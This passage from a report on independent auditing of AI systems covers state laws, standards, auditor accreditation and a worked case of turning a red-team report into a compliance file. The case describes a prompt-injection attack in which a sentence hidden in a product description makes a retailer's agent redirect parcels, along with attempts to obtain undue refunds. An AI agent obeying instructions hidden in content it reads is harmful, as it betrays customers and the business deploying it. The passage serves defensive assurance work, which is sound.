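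The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Before releasing a new model, it must also disclose in a published report how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. This requires only disclosure, so a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini, so a tester who discovers a breach can report it but can't sue under the Act.

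New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 also require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither state required independent audits. California has since adopted SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal mainly with the people doing the checking. As first proposed, SB 813 would have had the state recognise private bodies to certify AI developers' safety, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Legislators amended both bills before passing them, so a lab that wants to work under them will need to check the enacted text for who must enrol, what counts as an audit and when the duties start.

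The White House accord is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, a board committee and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could therefore keep its promise by having an outsider check its paperwork, without anyone trying a new attack on a model.

### Formal standards

Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standards below cover different subjects, and a university lab may need only one or two of them.

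| Standard | What it covers | Who checks | Use to a university lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal reviews | A certification body | Little, since the certificate doesn't measure a model's behaviour |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence and impartiality of bodies that certify AI management systems | An accreditation body | None, unless the university wants to become a certifier |
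| ISO/IEC 17025 | Whether a laboratory can run particular tests competently and produce valid results | An accreditation body | Good for fixed tests, harder to apply to open-ended attacks |
| SOC 2 | An organisation's controls over security and, where included, matters such as confidentiality and privacy | A licensed accountant, who gives an opinion | Helps persuade a developer to trust the lab with secrets |
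| AEF-1 | Minimum conditions for an outside evaluation of AI | The tester and developer can write it into their contract | Useful when negotiating access |

A buyer who sees "ISO certified" in a developer's brochure should ask which standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might show that the developer reviews its AI risks each year, but not that its chatbot resists jailbreaks. The buyer should also check the type of any SOC 2 report, because a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

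ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard that most closely matches the work of a testing lab. Accreditors assess a lab's staff, methods, records and estimates of uncertainty for specific tests. A lab could probably gain accreditation for running a fixed virology exam with a known marking scheme. Accrediting someone's ability to invent new jailbreaks would be much harder, because nobody can validate a method that the tester has not yet devised.

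AEF-1 was written for outside evaluations of AI. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but note that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code specifies when each kind of access is necessary. A tester whose contract only cites AEF-1 could therefore still be arguing about access to log-probabilities after the work has begun.

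### Assurance levels and who should be allowed to test

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can judge how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

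Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These assurance levels are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3. A tester could have full access to a model's weights and still produce a low-assurance audit if they accepted the company's claims about its monitors without checking them.

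Brundage and colleagues want a programme to accredit auditors, with tiers and specialties, because an assurance level is of little use if auditors can award it to themselves. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US-listed companies. The European policy institute interface wants the AI Office to oversee an accreditation scheme for evaluators. The Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

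There is a strong case for accrediting testers where a law relies on their results. Under the EU Code, developers choose their own evaluators and explain why they qualify. A developer could pick an undemanding tester with an impressive list of publications, and the AI Office would have to judge that tester's competence each time. An accreditor could check competence and security once, so small testing labs wouldn't need a separate security review for every developer.

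But accreditation could shut out small and critical groups. Suppose it cost €60,000 a year in fees and staff time. A large consulting firm could easily afford that, but a university lab might have to give up a doctoral student. Established firms would probably help write the standards, since they have the staff to sit on committees, and they might favour the methods they already sell. A group that had embarrassed a powerful developer would have reason to worry about who could withdraw its accreditation. These are predictions, since there is no established accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors. But outsiders without official status have caught important failures before. *Gender Shades*, for example, exposed failures in facial recognition.

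Brundage and colleagues offer partial answers. With specialty endorsements, a biology lab wouldn't have to prove that it can audit a data centre, and small groups could join a consortium or work as subcontractors. Their safe harbor proposal is more worrying because it would make legal protection depend on following established best practices. If accredited firms set those practices, a researcher with an unfamiliar method could lose protection even if they test carefully and report privately.

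Testers should therefore need accreditation to produce evidence that a law relies on, but not to test a public model, publish the results or receive safe harbor. Regulators should also have to consider reproducible findings from unaccredited groups. If a student shows the AI Office a jailbreak that works in 14 of 20 attempts, the Office can repeat the test itself, whether or not the student is accredited.

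## Turning a research report into compliance evidence

Fernley asks the bank what it means by an "independent assessment". The bank wants a test of the agent, written up so that its risk staff can approve the connection now and its auditors can check that decision three years later. By the time the bank replies, the research company has finished testing and sent Fernley a report containing transcripts and success rates. The report could become a good conference paper, but the bank can't use it as it stands.

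### What a paper usually leaves out

While readers of a paper want to know whether a finding holds for AI agents in general, the bank needs to know whether it holds for the agent it is about to connect and who will pay if the testers were wrong.

The bank needs the build number, the model version, and the agent's instructions, tools and filters, but a paper can describe its target as just "a commercial agent with access to tools". Brundage and colleagues warn that a small change to the filters or tools can make an earlier result misleading even if the model stays the same. They recommend listing the conditions each conclusion depends on and letting the conclusion lapse when one of them no longer holds. Fernley's conclusion could lapse when the developer updates the model, when the agent gets a new tool, or when someone raises the €200 refund limit.

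Each finding also needs a link to a requirement, such as a clause in the bank's contract or a line in Fernley's refund policy. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a 5% success rate is a pass or a failure. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, says she has to help clients define "good" every time. The file should state how serious each flaw is, who will fix it and by when, and what happened when the tester tried the attack again.

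The bank may want to reconstruct the test long after the researchers have finished. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, advises them to record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the testers rewrote their AI attacker's instructions after 120 failed refund attempts, the file should include both versions. Otherwise a reader might assume all 300 attempts used the rewritten version.

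Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes in the testing. Suppose the code that looked for improper refunds checked only card payments, but the agent had been handing out vouchers. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, says it is almost entirely unresolved who is liable in such cases. Fernley's contract should therefore state which mistakes the research company will pay for, up to what amount, and whether its insurance covers them. Fernley should also ask its own insurer what it covers, since Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun moving to exclude harm caused by AI.

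The file also needs a signature. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work, and they cite research on financial audits in which requiring a signature improved the results. In a signed statement of independence, the research company would disclose that Fernley paid for the test, chose the attacks and could have cancelled the contract. The company would also confirm that it owns no part of Fernley and sells Fernley nothing else.

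Even a complete file covers only part of what a buyer has to check. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* (2026), which is for organisations that buy AI and similar systems, lists legal compliance, monitoring, an understanding of the terms of use, and due diligence. A red-team report helps with due diligence, but the buyer still has to monitor the agent after launch.

### How much do researchers know about compliance?

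Research teams plausibly know little about commercial compliance, but direct evidence is limited. The best sources are expert judgements, interviews and government consultations, none of which tested what researchers know.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) compares six kinds of organisation that could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It rates evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo high on AI expertise but low on compliance review expertise, because they had never done such a review. The ratings are the judgement of the paper's 14 authors, including one from METR, and they measure experience more than knowledge.

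They are also from May 2025. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports look a lot like compliance work, so a research-based tester can evidently learn to do it.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms struggle to find people with the full range of skills, which probably includes machine learning, law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors in every role need to understand regulation, and that firms train their own staff because practical courses are scarce and training is expensive. This evidence is about assurance firms rather than university labs, but if specialist firms can't find suitable courses, few doctoral students are likely to have taken one. Brundage and colleagues suggest supplemental training for academics, who already have many of the technical skills that audits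 require.

The available guides offer researchers little help with compliance work such as writing the bank's file. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results, and the Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments excludes regulatory compliance.

The rest of the case is an inference from researchers' incentives. Researchers get credit for finding a new attack, but little for matching it to a specific contract clause or keeping the logs for three years. This inference seems sound for university labs but is weaker for research companies, whose customers can refuse to rehire them if a report isn't useful.

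### Passed checklists and untested systems

Compliance specialists have the opposite gap, and the evidence for it is about as strong because it comes largely from the same sources. Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms, consulting firms, security audit firms and law firms low on AI expertise, with little or no knowledge of frontier AI and the common ways of reducing its risks. They rated specialist AI audit firms medium. These firms mostly examine products built on other companies' models, which makes them less suited to a frontier developer but suits a deployer like Fernley.

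Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, thinks technologists need to read the professional literature on assurance and assurance firms need to do more than audit processes. "Neither community has fully made that move yet," he writes in a passage that Fathom quotes. He also told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown sells audits and wants auditors accredited, so he has a stake in the subject, but he criticises his own profession as well as technologists.

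Buying a tool doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The UK government says the quality of assurance products and services is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

If Fernley had hired only the compliance firm, the firm would have confirmed that the agent has a filter on incoming messages, that a manager approved the refund limit and that staff read the alerts every morning. But the filter checks only what customers write, so a seller could still have hidden an instruction in a product description and redirected a parcel. The firm's checklist didn't cover this attack because nobody there knew that an agent could follow instructions in a product description.

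Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework is good enough. They warn that reviews can become box-ticking when a company's commitments are vague enough to permit almost anything.

Brundage and colleagues share this concern. They support it with failures in other industries, such as the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they link to excessive self-certification. They do not cite a documented case of an AI system that passed a checklist and then failed. The danger is still plausible, since a checklist can include only the failures its writers have thought of.

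### Fernley's results, written up twice

Suppose the research company has two main results for build 14 of the agent. It made 300 attempts to get refunds that Fernley didn't owe, and none succeeded. It also confirmed that a hidden sentence in a product description could redirect a customer's parcel. A paper might report this as follows:

> All 300 attempts to get undue refunds from a retailer's agent failed, but a sentence hidden in a product description made the agent redirect parcels in 14 of 20 sessions. The same sentence worked in 9 of 20 sessions on a simple agent with the same model, and in 4 of 20 with another developer's model, so the weakness is not specific to one product.

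This is a fair summary, and it emphasises what would interest other researchers, a weakness that several products share. It doesn't identify the build or mention a repair, because the finding would be just as interesting without them. The compliance file needs much more:

| Entry | Refund attempts | Parcel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Product tested | Build 14, with the model version, instructions, tools, filters and test dates | The same |
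| Requirement | The bank's condition that the agent pays only refunds that the order records support | Fernley's rule that the agent changes an address only when the customer asks |
| Result | 0 of 300; for attacks like these, the true rate could still be about 1% | 14 of 20 |
| Severity | No flaw to rate | High, because any seller could use the trick at almost no cost |
| Remedy | None | Code that blocks an address change until the customer confirms it by email; Fernley's head of engineering is responsible |
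| Retest on build 15 | Due before the launch | No address changed in 20 sessions, but the agent tried to change it in 6 |
| Records | Transcripts, payment logs and both versions of the AI attacker's instructions | Transcripts and address logs, with the hidden sentence in a restricted file |
| Valid until | The model, the tools or the refund limit changes | The model, the tools or the confirmation code changes |
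| Responsible for errors | The research company, up to the limit in its contract | The same |

The refund result is now out of date because the research company made all 300 refund attempts on build 14, and the repaired version, build 15, handles orders differently. The company must either repeat the attempts or explain why the new code can't affect refunds. Repeating them is safer and should take little work, because the scripts already exist. Suppose the company repeats them and all 300 fail again.

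Fernley's head of customer service then drafts a covering letter to the bank. She should delete its claims that the agent is "proven secure against refund fraud", that the parcel flaw is "fixed" and that an independent tester has "certified" the product.

The refund result covers only the attacks in the test. Those attacks might still succeed occasionally, and a trick that nobody tried might work. In the retest of the parcel flaw, the agent still obeyed the hidden sentence in 6 of 20 sessions, and only Fernley's code stopped the address changes. Fernley can say in the letter that the trick changed no addresses in the retest, but not that the agent resists hidden instructions. Another hidden sentence might make the agent give a customer a false delivery date. The research company tested the agent but didn't certify anything. If Fernley calls the company independent in the letter, it should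 enclose the signed statement of independence.

The bank doesn't need the hidden sentence itself, which may still work on other retailers' agents. The compliance firm could read it, watch the retest and confirm both in writing.

### Three ways to produce the file

Fernley could pair its research company with a compliance partner. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: the client hires each firm separately, hires a consortium, or hires one firm that subcontracts to the other. The two firms can cover each other's gaps, but extra contracts raise the initial cost, and each firm may blame the other for a mistake. Naming a lead firm in the contract would help with the second problem.

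Little pricing information is public. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that the most limited of their frontier AI audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Fernley's test covers one agent and doesn't involve any developer's secrets, so it should cost far less.

Alternatively, a research company could do both jobs. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises reproducible transcripts, severity judgements, raw data from each attempt, and "methodology documentation that satisfies regulators and auditors". These are a vendor's claims, aimed mainly at companies that build models. The page doesn't name a standard that the documentation meets, give a price or offer a signed opinion. Transcripts and raw data would be useful to a compliance officer, but a buyer should ask to see a sample file and speak to an auditor who has accepted one.

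Gray Swan also sells training that makes models safer. A customer could therefore pay one company to find a weakness, repair it and judge the repair. This would probably be quick, but the company would have a reason to approve its own work, so someone else should do the final retest.

A reporting template is the cheapest option. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist and a three-page template for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. The checklist covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and whether the report states in advance which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. Fernley could likewise write down before testing that a single improper refund would postpone the launch, which would make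 such a refund harder to explain away later.

STREAM needs adapting for this purpose. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for benchmarks, which they regard as methodologically distinct from red teaming, and they stress that it addresses the quality of the reporting, not the test. A tester could therefore complete every line of its summary checklist for a badly designed test. The checklist also has no entries for repairs, retesting, liability or the tester's independence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier developers' reports with STREAM, partly to find out which of its recommendations are hard to follow.

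The ratings below are mostly inferences from how each arrangement works, since nobody appears to have compared them directly.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tester with a compliance partner | Highest, because of the extra contracts | Slow the first time, faster once the firms know each other | Potentially strongest, if each firm can report disagreements and neither sells the repair |
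| Research company offering both | Probably lower, with one contract | Probably fastest for a complete file | Weaker if the company also sells the repair |
| Template such as STREAM | Little beyond staff time | Fast, but the file remains incomplete | No change, because the same tester fills it in |

Fernley can combine the first and last of these at modest cost, because it already employs a compliance firm. The research company fills in an adapted template and signs for the test. The compliance firm spends a week matching the findings to the bank's conditions and checking the records, and signs for that work. The contract names the research company as the lead, and the statement of independence discloses the compliance firm's other work for Fernley.

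The bank accepts the file and connects the agent, on condition that Fernley repeats both sets of attacks whenever the developer updates the model. After each update, the bank will treat the file as expired and Fernley's staff will approve every refund by hand until Fernley has repeated the attacks.
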